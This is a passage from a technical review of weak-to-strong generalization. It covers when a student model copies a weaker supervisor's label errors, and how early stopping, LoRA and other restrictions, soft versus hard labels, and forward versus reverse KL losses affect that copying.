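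The similarity measure in this model has two parts. The first, linear part lets the student learn patterns that many inputs share. The second part in effect compares each training input only with itself, so the student can use it to fit one label without changing its answers to new inputs. Let b be the size of the second part divided by the size of the linear part.

Suppose training continues until the student fits every label exactly. For a shared pattern of strength s, the linear part then contributes only the fraction

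s / (s + b)

of what it would contribute if b were zero. The second part fits whatever remains. This shrinkage keeps the random labels from having too much influence on new predictions, much as a penalty on large weights would.

Stopping early improves accuracy exactly when

b < π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

With 10% random labels, the threshold is about 0.94, and with 40% it is about 3.4. Below the threshold, the built-in shrinkage is too weak, and stopping early partly compensates. At or above it, the student does best by training to the end. The threshold does not depend on the amount of training data.

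The paper's phase diagram shows these cases. For students exactly at the threshold, fitting every label gives the lowest test error of any kernel in the family at any stopping time. Even where stopping helps, the benefit can be small. It was around 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points in much of that region for one kernel the researchers examined in detail. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová do not claim that deep networks learn features with the same geometry, and they leave open what causes the networks' behavior.

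The result does not carry over to systematic errors, because it depends on the wrong labels being unpredictable from the input. The student can fit a random error with the part of the kernel that affects one training example, so the error has little effect on new inputs. But it can fit a systematic error with the shared patterns that also carry the right answers.

If all 1,400 automobiles had carried the label "dog", a network that fitted those labels would probably classify new automobiles as dogs too. A test with only cats and dogs would not reveal the problem.

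We can also replace the coin flips in the kernel model with a supervisor that applies a slightly wrong linear rule to every input. The model's inputs are spread evenly in all directions, so the true rule and the supervisor's error are equally strong on average. By symmetry, the rule the student learns centers on the supervisor's rule at every stopping time, so neither stopping early nor training to the end moves it toward the true rule.

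Real annotation errors can also leave little time to stop training before the model learns them. In the name-finding study by Merdjanovska and colleagues, a pretrained language model's predictions matched real errors from the start of training, but the model memorized simulated errors much later.

### Stopping rules a developer can use

No rule that uses only weak labels can always choose correctly when to stop training, because the same labels are consistent with different true values. If the supervisor adds $30,000 for a garden that is really worth $20,000, stopping early may help. If the garden is worth $30,000, the student should keep training, but the weak labels are the same in both cases. For the same reason, a developer in Li and Cai's examples can't tell whether a student is better than its supervisor.

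The available rules differ in what they require:

| Rule | What it requires | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop when accuracy on held-out weak labels peaks | Weak labels the student has not trained on | Counts copied systematic errors as successes |
| Stop when accuracy on a small clean set peaks | Correct labels, often several hundred or more | Correct labels may be unavailable for the hardest questions |
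| Stop after a fixed amount of training | A guess, or experience with similar tasks | The best amount varies with the task and the models |

Stopping training when the error on held-out weak labels stops falling can detect memorization but not error copying. In the example with the slow error, the student's true error is lowest near time 2.7, but its error against the supervisor's labels keeps falling, from about 0.15 at that point to below 0.001 at time 30. Under this rule, training would continue until the student was almost a copy of the supervisor.

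Burns and colleagues used this rule for their main language-task results, with at most two passes through the data. The figures above suggest that it recovered 5 of the possible 15 PGR points, but this is a rough estimate because the figures are medians over many pairs of models and tasks.

A small set of questions with correct labels exposes both kinds of error. The number of questions a developer needs depends mainly on how close the candidate stopping points are in accuracy. Suppose the student is 82% accurate at one point and 80% at another, and on 6% of questions it is right at one point and wrong at the other. With n clean questions, the standard error of the estimated difference is about √(0.06/n). A 2-point difference is therefore twice its standard error with about 600 questions, while a 1-point difference with the same amount of disagreement needs about 2,400.

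If the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, a 2-point difference equals 10 PGR points, the difference between the two rules in the language tasks. A few hundred correct labels may therefore be enough to find out whether a student has trained much too long, but not to find the exact peak. A developer who compares many stopping points should also measure the chosen student's accuracy on separate questions, because the best score is probably partly luck.

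The clean questions must also include the kinds the supervisor gets wrong. If experts can verify only easy questions, and the supervisor gets those right, the student may score well on those while it learns the supervisor's mistakes on hard ones.

Li and Cai show that training on the clean labels can be a worse use of them than choosing between students. In their regression model, combining weak supervisors with a few clean labels can beat every method that uses the clean labels alone. This happens when there are few clean labels relative to the complexity of the target and the best combination of supervisors captures most of the signal.

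Developers can also decide in advance how long to train. Burns and colleagues trained for five passes over the data in chess and one in reward modeling, without early stopping in either case.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025) supports limiting the amount of weak supervision. Its experiments trained students on between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens. A student larger than its teacher at first achieved a lower loss, but with enough teacher output its loss rose again until it matched the teacher's. According to the paper, a larger student can represent everything its teacher does, and enough examples eventually lead it to do so. This explains why the student's advantage disappears but, as the paper notes, not why the student had one.

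More tokens meant more training steps, so these results do not show whether extra data or longer training was responsible. They also don't give a budget that would suit another pair of models. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports that the helpful range can split in two. In some regression settings, the student beats its teacher with a small number of labels, does worse with more, and beats it again with more still. A developer who stopped adding labels when the gain disappeared would miss the second range.

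The usual way to set a training budget is to tune it on a case where the answers are known. With weak supervision, that case may have a smaller student or a more capable supervisor, and so a smaller gap between them. In reward modeling, students with large gaps often peaked earlier in training, so a budget that works for a small gap could be too long for a large one.

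## Restricting what the student can fit

Early stopping limits how long a student trains, while other methods limit how much training can change the student, however long it runs. These methods are meant to preserve the student's pretrained knowledge and allow only enough change for it to learn the main task. If fitting the supervisor's errors would take a larger or more complicated change, the student can't learn them.

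Fine-tuning a model on weak labels can make it worse. Burns and colleagues found that some chess models fine-tuned on labels from much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same models without fine-tuning.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, compares such restrictions to a prior in Bayesian statistics, meaning a belief held before seeing the data. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's way of labeling than for the truth, because the supervisor's way of labeling predicts them more accurately. A student with a strong enough prior toward the truth can still learn it. A restriction therefore helps only if pretraining has already made the right answers easier to learn than the supervisor's mistakes.

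### What each tool limits

| Tool | What the developer does | What it limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight decay | Shrinks every weight slightly at each training step | The size of the weights |
| Dropout | Switches off randomly chosen units at each training step | Reliance on any few units |
| Low-rank adapters (LoRA) | Freezes the model and trains a small addition to its weight matrices | The number of independent directions in which each matrix can change |
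| Final-layer training | Freezes everything except the last layer | The features the student can use |
| A smaller student | Starts from a smaller pretrained model | Total capacity and, usually, pretrained knowledge |

Weight decay is roughly equivalent to adding λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. A weight then stays large only if it lowers the rest of the loss enough to offset the added penalty. In full fine-tuning, this pulls the weights toward zero rather than toward their pretrained values, so strong weight decay can also remove some of what the student learned in pretraining. A penalty on the distance from the pretrained model, like the one Le and colleagues put on internal features, is better suited to restricting what the student fits while preserving that knowledge.

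LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, keeps W fixed, and trains only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so LoRA adjusts only 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many.

A low-rank change can still be large. The 65,536 adjustable numbers in a single matrix already outnumber the 50,000 weak labels in the chess experiment, so counting weights doesn't show that a student is unable to memorize the labels. But rank does affect how closely a model fits its training data. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) tested this with CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text. The gap between training and test performance generally grew with the rank, but more slowly than the paper's worst-case bound.

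The projection account describes training only the final layer, since the features stay fixed. Choosing a smaller student is the crudest method because it usually reduces knowledge as well as capacity.

### Results with language models

Burns and colleagues tried several of these tools. Stronger weight decay and dropout did not significantly improve on ordinary fine-tuning, and neither did LoRA at any rank they tried. They also trained the final layer first and then the whole model, a method meant to protect pretrained features from distortion, and again saw no gain.

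The team describes these experiments as preliminary and did not fully tune each method. It suggests the methods might have failed because students in this setup were already poor at imitating weak labels, which left little copying to prevent. Regularization, the general name for such restrictions, could matter more where students fit weak labels well.

The most extreme restriction is to leave the student's weights unchanged. Burns and colleagues put five examples with weak labels in the prompt and had the student judge a new item. On seven language tasks, this worked poorly for smaller students, but for the largest ones it matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss was generally still better. The comparison may overstate how well prompting works, because the models had probably seen similar questions in pretraining.

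EleutherAI repeated the three-step experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 with half a billion weights to supervise Llama 3 with 8 billion. All the models were nearly perfect on four of the 25 datasets, and the student outperformed its supervisor on each of the other 21. The team then tried to increase this gain, mostly without success.

In one attempt, the student relabeled its own training data, and a fresh copy of Llama then trained on the new labels. This should limit the damage from overfitting, because if the student is better than its supervisor on that data, even a model that imitates the student perfectly should improve on the weak labels. Two rounds of relabeling brought no consistent improvement.

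Another attempt used much simpler students, which read the activations of Llama's middle layer. One was a nearest-neighbor classifier, which judged each item by the weak labels of the 50 most similar training examples. The other was a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. EleutherAI used their predictions in three ways:

- as final answers, in place of a fine-tuned student's
- to find and drop the 10% of training examples where they disagreed most with the weak labels
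- as new labels for training the student

All three methods did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training, although they occasionally beat it on individual datasets. Tightening the restrictions didn't help. Using more than 50 neighbors steadily lowered performance on most datasets, and in the cases where logistic regression worked, it did best near the penalty the team had already chosen.

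EleutherAI also tested other losses in place of cross-entropy. A version of the confidence loss did better on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). Two other losses were not convincingly better either.

The team suggests that ordinary training may already draw out nearly all of the student's knowledge of these tasks, but cautions that larger models might behave differently. The experiments don't test whether restriction helps, since every fine-tuned student used rank-8 LoRA and none was compared with a fully fine-tuned one.

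### Adapters and wrong labels

The evidence in favor of restriction comes mainly from artificial label errors. Kim, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning*, compared full fine-tuning of BERT with four methods that train only a small set of weights, including LoRA. One task was to sort film reviews into five grades of sentiment. The table gives the highest test accuracy during training, followed by the average over the last few passes:

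| Errors in the training labels | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40%, random | 50.6 → 42.9 | 50.2 → 47.5 |
| 40%, favoring particular wrong grades | 46.1 → 37.4 | 47.2 → 41.8 |
| 40%, dependent on the text | 49.0 → 43.9 | 49.1 → 46.9 |
| 60%, random | 47.9 → 35.5 | 48.2 → 46.1 |
| 60%, dependent on the text | 44.8 → 38.9 | 44.2 → 39.8 |

LoRA's advantage appears almost entirely late in training. The two methods' best results during training are within about one point of each other. LoRA therefore has much the same effect as well-timed early stopping, but it is still useful to a developer who has no correct labels and can't tell when to stop.

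The advantage also depends on the kind of error. With 60% of labels wrong, LoRA's lead late in training was 10.6 points when the errors were random but only 0.9 when they depended on the text. A weak supervisor's errors are more like the text-dependent kind. Another task involved sorting banking questions into 77 categories. When 40% of its labels were wrong and the errors favored particular categories, LoRA's peak accuracy was 2.4 points below that of full fine-tuning, although it ended 7.2 points ahead.

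The restricted models fitted wrong labels less closely, but they also had more trouble learning the correctly labeled examples. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the wrong labels using up part of the models' limited capacity. To reduce the problem, they use each example's loss to estimate whether its label is right, and make examples with suspect labels bypass the added weights in most layers. With 60% text-dependent errors, this raised LoRA's accuracy late in training from 39.8% to 44.8%. The method relies on wrong labels having higher losses early in training, so it would probably miss a supervisor error that the student learns as fast as the right answers.

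Adapters don't always help, even when errors are random. LoRA was slightly less accurate than full fine-tuning in the GPT-2 test from *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, where 40% of sentiment labels were flipped. None of these tests used labels from a weak supervisor.

### When a penalty corrects the supervisor

Moniri and Hassani (2025) give a more exact answer for simple models in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They analyze ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty λ on the sum of squared weights. The supervisor trains on n true values with added noise of variance σ². The student trains on fresh inputs labeled by the supervisor. Both use the same d features, which are independent and have equal variance.

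The best penalty for the supervisor is λ* = σ²d/n. Moniri and Hassani prove, for large datasets with many features, that the outcome depends on how the supervisor's actual penalty compares with this value:

- If the supervisor's penalty is λ* or higher, the student never does better than the supervisor, whatever its own penalty.
- If the supervisor's penalty is too low and the student has more labels than features, the student does better with any positive penalty below a certain limit.
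- If the supervisor's penalty is too low and the student has fewer labels than features, the student can do better only under a further condition. Even then, its penalty must be neither too small nor too large.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose the student has unlimited labels and the features are perfectly balanced in the supervisor's training data. Each model's penalty then multiplies all the weights by the same factor, 1/(1 + λ). Let a be the product of the two factors. If the true weights have a total squared size of 1 and the noise in the supervisor's unpenalized estimates has a total squared size of v, the student's expected error is

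(1 − a)² + a²v

The first term is the error from shrinking the true signal, and the second is the noise that remains. Their sum is smallest at a = 1/(1 + v), where v = σ²d/n = λ*.

With 500 features, 2,000 training labels and a noise variance of 1, v is 0.25. A supervisor with no penalty has an error of 0.25. A student with a penalty of 0.25 shrinks the supervisor's weights to 80% of their size and has an error of 0.20. If the student's penalty exceeds two thirds, its error is larger than the supervisor's. If the supervisor had used a penalty of 0.25, its weights would already be the right size, and any further shrinking by the student would increase the error.

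This student is more accurate, but its predictions are still the supervisor's multiplied by 0.8. If both models answered "yes" to positive predictions and "no" to negative ones, the student would copy all of the supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones.

A penalty that reflects pretraining can help the student more. In a second model, Moniri and Hassani give the student a lower penalty along one direction learned in pretraining. If that direction is close enough to the right one, the student can beat even a supervisor that used the best possible penalty. In the example above, the noise is spread over 500 features, so about 1/500 of it lies along any one direction. A student that could move only along exactly the right direction would have an error of about 0.0005. If the pretrained direction has little to do with the task, the student gains nothing from it.

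### Variance and bias in the supervisor's errors

Some of a supervisor's errors come from the particular examples and noisy labels it trained on, and would change if it trained on another sample. Statisticians call this variance. Bias is the error that remains when you average many supervisors trained on different samples. It can arise, for instance, when they all have too few features. In the ridge example, the student's penalty removes variance, but it can't correct the bias of a supervisor whose penalty was too high, because that supervisor's weights are already too small.

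Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, extend the analysis to ridge regression on randomly generated features. They study the scaling law, which describes how fast the error falls as the supervisor's number n of correctly labeled training examples grows. The error falls roughly as n^(−γ), so a larger γ means it falls faster.

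| Supervisor | Can the student have a larger γ? |
| --- | --- |
| Best possible settings | No |
| Error mostly variance | Always, with suitable settings |
| Error mostly bias | Only under narrow conditions |

If the features' strength falls as k^(−1.5), where k is a feature's rank, and the target is moderately smooth (r = 0.5 in the paper's notation), the best achievable γ is 0.6, so ten times as much data cuts the error by a factor of about 4. A supervisor with too small a penalty might have a γ of only 0.2, which would cut its error by a factor of about 1.6. A well-chosen student trained on that supervisor's labels still gets a γ of 0.6. Wu and colleagues show that a student can achieve the best rate even when its supervisor's error doesn't fall at all with more data.

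The student in this example improves on its supervisor by being simpler. Ignoring constants, a supervisor with 10,000 examples fits about 1,600 independent components of the data, most of which add more noise than signal, while the student fits about 40. A student can improve the scaling law only if it fits fewer components than the supervisor, whether the limit comes from its penalty, its number of labels or its number of features.

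When the supervisor's error is mostly bias, the conditions for improvement are much stricter. The target must be smooth enough, and the student must have more features than the supervisor but fit fewer components. The improvement disappears if both models have unlimited features, or if the student has unlimited labels. These results concern how fast error falls, so they don't rule out an improvement by a constant factor.

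For a language model, a developer could estimate how much of the supervisor's error is bias and how much is variance by training several supervisors on different samples of correct labels. Mistakes that only a few supervisors make are mostly variance, while those that nearly all of them make are mostly bias. These shared mistakes include those caused by a small model's lack of ability or by a cue that misleads every supervisor, and the theory gives the least reason to expect that restricting the student will remove them.

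### The cost of blocking a simple error

A restriction that stops the student from learning a wrong pattern also stops it from learning correct patterns of the same kind. Take the supervisor that adds $30,000 for a garden worth $20,000. Suppose half the houses have gardens and the student gets the average price right. A student that can use gardens learns the supervisor's figure and misprices every house by $5,000. If the developer prevents it from using gardens, the error rises to $10,000 per house.

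Simple errors are also the hardest to block. A rule such as "reject the longest prompts" may need a change in only one direction, which even LoRA with a rank of 1 allows, while judging science questions may need changes in many. A limit tight enough to keep the student from learning the rule would probably also keep it from learning much of the task. The OpenAI team's linear students had fixed features and a light penalty on large weights, yet they barely improved on their supervisors.

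A tight restriction can reduce accuracy even with perfect supervision. In the same team's probe experiment, a final layer trained on correct labels was 10 points less accurate than a fully fine-tuned model. A student restricted in this way would have to copy far fewer of its supervisor's errors to make up the difference.

### Separating capacity from knowledge

Small and large students usually differ in both trainable capacity and pretrained knowledge, so comparing them doesn't show whether restricting what a student can fit reduces its copying of the supervisor's errors. An experiment could vary capacity and knowledge separately.

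Researchers would vary capacity by fine-tuning one pretrained model with only the final layer trainable, with LoRA at several ranks, and in full. They would vary knowledge by using checkpoints from different stages of one pretraining run, which keeps the architecture and the number of trainable weights the same. They would train each combination on a real supervisor's labels and, for comparison, on correct labels with random errors added at the supervisor's error rate.

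The learning rate needs separate tuning for each rank because the best rate depends on the rank. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a study of how students pick up traits from a teacher's outputs, tunes it for every rank and for full fine-tuning. It reports each setup at the learning rate that transfers the trait most strongly, excluding rates at which the student's writing becomes incoherent. Doing the same for error copying would show the worst case at each rank. A developer would also want results at the learning rate they would choose using only the weak labels.

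Every combination would need its own control student, trained on correct labels under the same restriction. Otherwise a tight limit could seem to reduce copying when it only made the student worse at the task and changed which questions it got wrong. Researchers should also compare students throughout training and at points where they match the same share of the weak labels. If a low-rank student copies fewer mistakes only at the end of training, the restriction may just have slowed its training. If it copies fewer when matching the same share of weak labels, and its control is still accurate, the restriction has changed which patterns the student learns.

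## Soft labels, hard labels and the choice of loss

A developer can also leave the student unrestricted and change either the weak labels or the loss that compares the student's predictions with them. Both choices affect how strongly each of the supervisor's mistakes influences the student.

### One prediction, three labels

Suppose a supervisor judges whether a proposed answer is right. It gives the correct verdict a probability of 45% and the incorrect verdict 55%. The developer can turn this prediction into a weak label in three ways:

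- A soft label keeps both probabilities.
- A most-probable hard label keeps only the verdict with the higher probability, which here is the incorrect one.
- A sampled hard label is a random draw from the two probabilities, so it is correct 45% of the time.

Let p be the student's probability for the correct verdict. Cross-entropy pushes the student's log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), by the label minus p. The soft label counts as 0.45 and the most-probable label as 0, while a sampled label is either 0 or 1. The table shows the size of the push toward the mistake:

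| Student's probability for the correct verdict | Soft label | Most-probable label | Sampled label, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 45% | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

If the student assigns equal probability to each label, the soft label pushes it toward the mistake a tenth as hard as the most probable label does. Sampled labels have the same average effect as soft ones, but each one pushes much harder, sometimes toward the mistake and sometimes away from it.

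With unlimited training on this item, the student assigns the correct verdict a probability of 45% if it learns from soft labels or freshly sampled labels, and 0% if it learns from most-probable labels. Both figures are below one half, so its verdict is wrong in every case. More generally, if the student can treat each input separately, the form of the label changes its final confidence but not its final answers.

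Training on soft labels and training on hard labels can lead to different answers when the student can't tell some inputs apart. Suppose the student treats three questions as one, and the supervisor gives the correct verdicts probabilities of 45%, 45% and 90%. The average is 60%, so a student trained on these soft labels gets all three right. Hard labels keep only the most probable verdict, which is correct for just one of the questions, so a student trained on them gets all three wrong. If the supervisor's probabilities were 55%, 55% and 10%, hard labels would produce the better student.

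### What a single label reveals

Even with limited data, a soft label gives the supervisor's uncertainty directly. A student trained only on sampled labels has to estimate that uncertainty from their frequencies. It would need about 400 labels on similar items for the gap between 45% and 50% to be twice the standard error.

Sampling also makes the labels less accurate. If a supervisor is 80% confident in its most probable label on every item, and those labels are right 80% of the time, its sampled labels are right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The extra errors are random, though, so they cancel with enough data.

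Because soft labels are more precise than hard labels, they also convey the supervisor's mistakes more exactly. Suppose the supervisor is a linear classifier with 300 features. Its log-odds are a weighted sum of those features plus a constant, so each soft label gives one equation with 301 unknowns. A student with the same features could recover the whole supervisor from 301 soft labels, including its errors on inputs it never labeled. A hard label only shows which side of the supervisor's decision boundary an input is on, so even thousands of them may not determine the boundary exactly.

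Soft labels should therefore help most when the supervisor is unsure about the items it gets wrong. If it assigns 98% probability to a wrong answer because of a misleading shortcut, the soft label is nearly the same as the hard one.

Students can also improve on hard labels they can fit perfectly. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) analyzes a simplified setting in which the supervisor's hard labels become almost as unreliable as random guesses. The student can represent the supervisor exactly, but given enough labels it still learns to classify new inputs well.

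### Labels in the original experiments

Burns and colleagues used soft labels for the language tasks and reward modeling. For chess, they used hard labels, which were the supervisor's most probable answers. In reward modeling, the supervisor scored each of two replies, and the researchers used a standard formula to convert the difference between the scores into a probability. A difference of 0 became a soft label of 50%, and a difference of 2 became 88%.

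Comparing these tasks doesn't show whether soft or hard labels are better. Students recovered the largest share of the performance gap on the language tasks and the smallest in reward modeling, even though both used soft labels. Chess used hard labels, but it also differs from the other two because the model has to produce a move instead of choosing between two options.

There is little direct evidence on how soft and hard labels compare. The OpenAI team and EleutherAI both used soft labels, but neither reports training the same student on both soft and hard labels from the same supervisor. EleutherAI did test a related change, which was to leave the student's own prediction unrounded in the confidence loss. This amounts to penalizing uncertain predictions, and it brought no convincing gain.

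The item from the start of the section shows how the weak label's form could affect the confidence loss. Suppose the student puts 90% on the correct verdict and the loss gives equal weight to the weak label and the student's rounded answer. The combined target for the correct verdict is then 72.5% with the soft label, but exactly 50% with the most-probable label. The soft label keeps the target above 50% because it includes the probability the supervisor gave to the correct verdict.

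Burns and colleagues also tried a target that multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1. On this item, the target gives the correct verdict a probability of 88%, so training would hardly change the student's prediction. In preliminary tests on two language tasks, this target beat ordinary training but did worse than the main confidence loss.

Another way to use the supervisor's probabilities is to discard doubtful labels. The team kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were only around 60% accurate, but stopped helping when their accuracy reached around 70% to 80%. Generalized cross-entropy, a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels, did not improve results.

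### How closely students match soft labels

Students often fail to match teachers that they could represent exactly. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton et al., 2021) showed this for image classifiers. In one test, the student and teacher were networks of the same design. Adding artificially generated pictures to the student's training set made it match its teacher more closely but lowered its accuracy on real test pictures.

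That result resembles the weak-to-strong case because a student that could have outperformed its teacher lost accuracy by imitating it. For large models that were still much less accurate than their teachers, closer imitation was associated with higher accuracy.

Later work differs on how useful close imitation is. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also studied students and teachers of the same design, including on small datasets. No student matched its teacher completely, but students whose predictions matched more often on test inputs also gained more from distillation. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between a student's performance and how closely its reasoning resembled its teacher's. That study compared written answers, whereas the image studies compared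 predicted categories, so the results don't directly conflict.

None of these studies used a much weaker teacher. A student that fails to match a better teacher's probabilities may miss useful information in them, but failing to match a weak supervisor's probabilities may keep the student from copying the supervisor's mistakes.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Let wᵢ be the supervisor's probability for answer i and pᵢ the student's. Because the measure is not symmetric, there are two versions:

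forward KL = sum of wᵢ log(wᵢ / pᵢ)

reverse KL = sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ / wᵢ)

Forward KL weights each answer by the supervisor's probability, so it heavily penalizes a student that assigns very low probability to an answer with high probability under the supervisor. Reverse KL weights each answer by the student's probability, so its penalty is large when the student assigns high probability to an answer with very low probability under the supervisor.

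For example, suppose a supervisor gives three answers 60%, 39% and 1%. One student concentrates on the first answer, and another spreads its probability almost evenly:

| Student's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 1.13 | 0.44 |
| 34%, 33%, 33% | 0.37 | 0.91 |

Forward KL favors a student that covers every answer the supervisor gives probability to (mass-covering), while reverse KL favors one that concentrates on the supervisor's top choice (mode-seeking). The difference affects where training ends only if the student can't match the supervisor exactly, because an exact match minimizes both.

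Ordinary fine-tuning on soft labels already minimizes forward KL, because its cross-entropy loss equals forward KL plus a term that depends only on the supervisor. Reverse KL needs soft labels, because a hard label gives some answers a probability of zero, and reverse KL is infinite for any student that gives those answers a nonzero probability.

Even when both losses have the same end point, they approach it differently. In a two-way task, the push on the student's log-odds toward the supervisor's probability w is

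forward KL: w − p

reverse KL: p(1 − p) × (log-odds of w − log-odds of p)

For the supervisor that gives the correct verdict 45%, the pushes toward the mistake are:

| Student's probability for the correct verdict | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 99% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| 99.9% | 0.55 | 0.01 |

Reverse KL pushes a confident student toward the weak supervisor's mistake less than forward KL does, and its push almost vanishes once the student is nearly certain of the correct verdict. But the factor p(1 − p) approaches zero as p nears either 0 or 1, so a correct weak label does equally little to correct a student that is confidently wrong.

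### Reverse KL in weak-to-strong training

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, tested reverse KL on reward models that chose the more harmless or the more helpful of two replies. They used GPT-2 and Pythia models, the largest of which had around a billion or more parameters. Supervisors and students each trained on about 4,000 comparisons, and students went through their data once.

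Across two datasets and six pairs of GPT-2 models, students trained with reverse KL were more accurate than those trained with forward KL in all 12 cases. Reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of student and supervisor in the usual loss, did at least as well as ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of the 12 cases. On the harmlessness data, it also kept an advantage when the confidence loss was added to both.

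The team argues that a weak supervisor's low-probability answers are unreliable and that mode-seeking lets the student ignore them. This probably can't explain the whole result, because each comparison had only two possible answers, and a student able to match the supervisor's probabilities would learn the same ones under either KL loss. The mode-seeking loss also updates confident students less strongly, which may matter more, particularly in a single pass, where training ends before the student has fitted the labels closely.

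Reverse cross-entropy is instead lowest when the model puts all its probability on the supervisor's most probable answer. With enough training, the model would become certain of a wrong answer to which the supervisor gave only 55% probability. Yao and colleagues warn that reverse KL, too, could amplify a weak model's biases or extreme noise.

They also prove a guarantee for reverse KL:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement

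Here KL divergence measures all three quantities, and the disagreement is the reverse KL that training minimizes. The guarantee has the same form as the one Charikar and colleagues proved for squared error. It also requires a reachable target and a convex class, but softmax generally makes the class non-convex.

A loss without a guarantee doesn't necessarily perform worse than one with a guarantee. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran simulations with numerical predictions and found that the student's gain roughly equaled its disagreement with the supervisor under both forward and reverse KL.

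### Calibration

Soft labels are most useful if the supervisor's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated.

A calibrated supervisor can still make systematic errors. The earlier supervisor mislabels only the chemistry items, which are 30% of the total. If it is 70% confident in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated overall, but its soft labels don't indicate that the chemistry answers are wrong.

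A common measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. In their study of capabilities and limitations, Yao and colleagues prove that, in a two-way task, the student's calibration error can differ from the supervisor's by at most

√(1 − e^(−D))

where D is the average forward KL between them. As the student imitates its supervisor more closely, D falls toward zero and the two calibration errors become equal. The limit is loose until the imitation is very close. With D = 0.01, it still allows a difference of 0.10, about twice the calibration error of the smallest models in their experiments (0.042 for GPT-2 and 0.049 for Pythia).

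In those experiments, larger students tended to be less well calibrated. Training them for more passes reduced both their calibration error and their accuracy, bringing each closer to the supervisor's. The largest GPT-2 student's accuracy eventually fell below its supervisor's 90.95%. Better calibration accompanied closer imitation in these runs, so it did not show that a student had avoided its supervisor's mistakes.

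### An error planted in the teacher

In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted a known error in the teacher, which makes it easier to measure how the loss affects copying. Their teachers are larger than their students, so this is ordinary distillation rather than weak-to-strong training, but the experiment isolates the effect of the loss.

The models received eight items, such as products or reviews, and had to write a list with a score for each. The researchers fine-tuned each teacher on lists, 20% of which stopped after the seventh item. The teachers then ended 19% to 22% of their sampled lists one item early. Before distillation, the students did this at most once in about 800 samples.

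The students trained by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher evaluates every token. The forward-KL version samples one token from the teacher at each position in the student's text and uses it as a hard label. The reverse-KL version makes each token the student wrote more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely otherwise. The researchers kept the prompts, starting models and learning rate the same.

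After 42 training steps, the share of the students' sampled lists that ended early had risen by:

| Student | Teacher | Teacher's error rate | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion | 19.4% | 13.4 points | under 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 8 billion | 21.8% | 19.6 points | 0 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 9 billion | 22.0% | 19.7 points | under 0.05 |
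| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 9 billion | 22.0% | 16.4 points | 0 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 9 billion | 22.0% | 14.8 points | −0.1 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 32 billion | 20.8% | 23.4 points | 0 |

Forward KL raised the student's error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, while reverse KL raised it by less than 0.05 points in every pair. The contrast also appeared when the planted error was a repeated item number, extra text after a database query, or a wrong number inside the query. With the Qwen3 teacher's error rate raised to 78%, the student trained with reverse KL still made no such errors in 42 steps, while forward KL raised the student's error rate by 62.8 points.

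Reverse KL left the Qwen3 student's decision to stop early almost unchanged, but it brought the student closer to the teacher elsewhere in the lists, especially on the scores.

### The student-probability factor

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the factor p(1 − p), where p is now the student's probability of making the error at a given point. Reverse KL averages over the student's choices, so an option the student almost never chooses contributes little. If the teacher makes the error 20% of the time and the student 0.07% of the time, the formulas above give a push of about 0.2 under forward KL and about 0.004 under reverse KL, which is nearly 50 times smaller.

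To test this explanation, the team changed the size of the training update at one point only, the decision after the seventh item. They kept its direction and left updates everywhere else alone. For this test they used versions of both losses that consider every possible next token, so the results don't depend on whether the student happens to sample the error. The table gives the share of lists that ended early after 42 steps:

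| Loss | Size of the update at the error decision | Qwen3 | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse KL | Unchanged | 0.05% | 0% |
| Reverse KL | Raised to forward KL's | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Forward KL | Unchanged | 17.1% | 20.5% |
| Forward KL | Lowered to reverse KL's | 8.8% | 0% |

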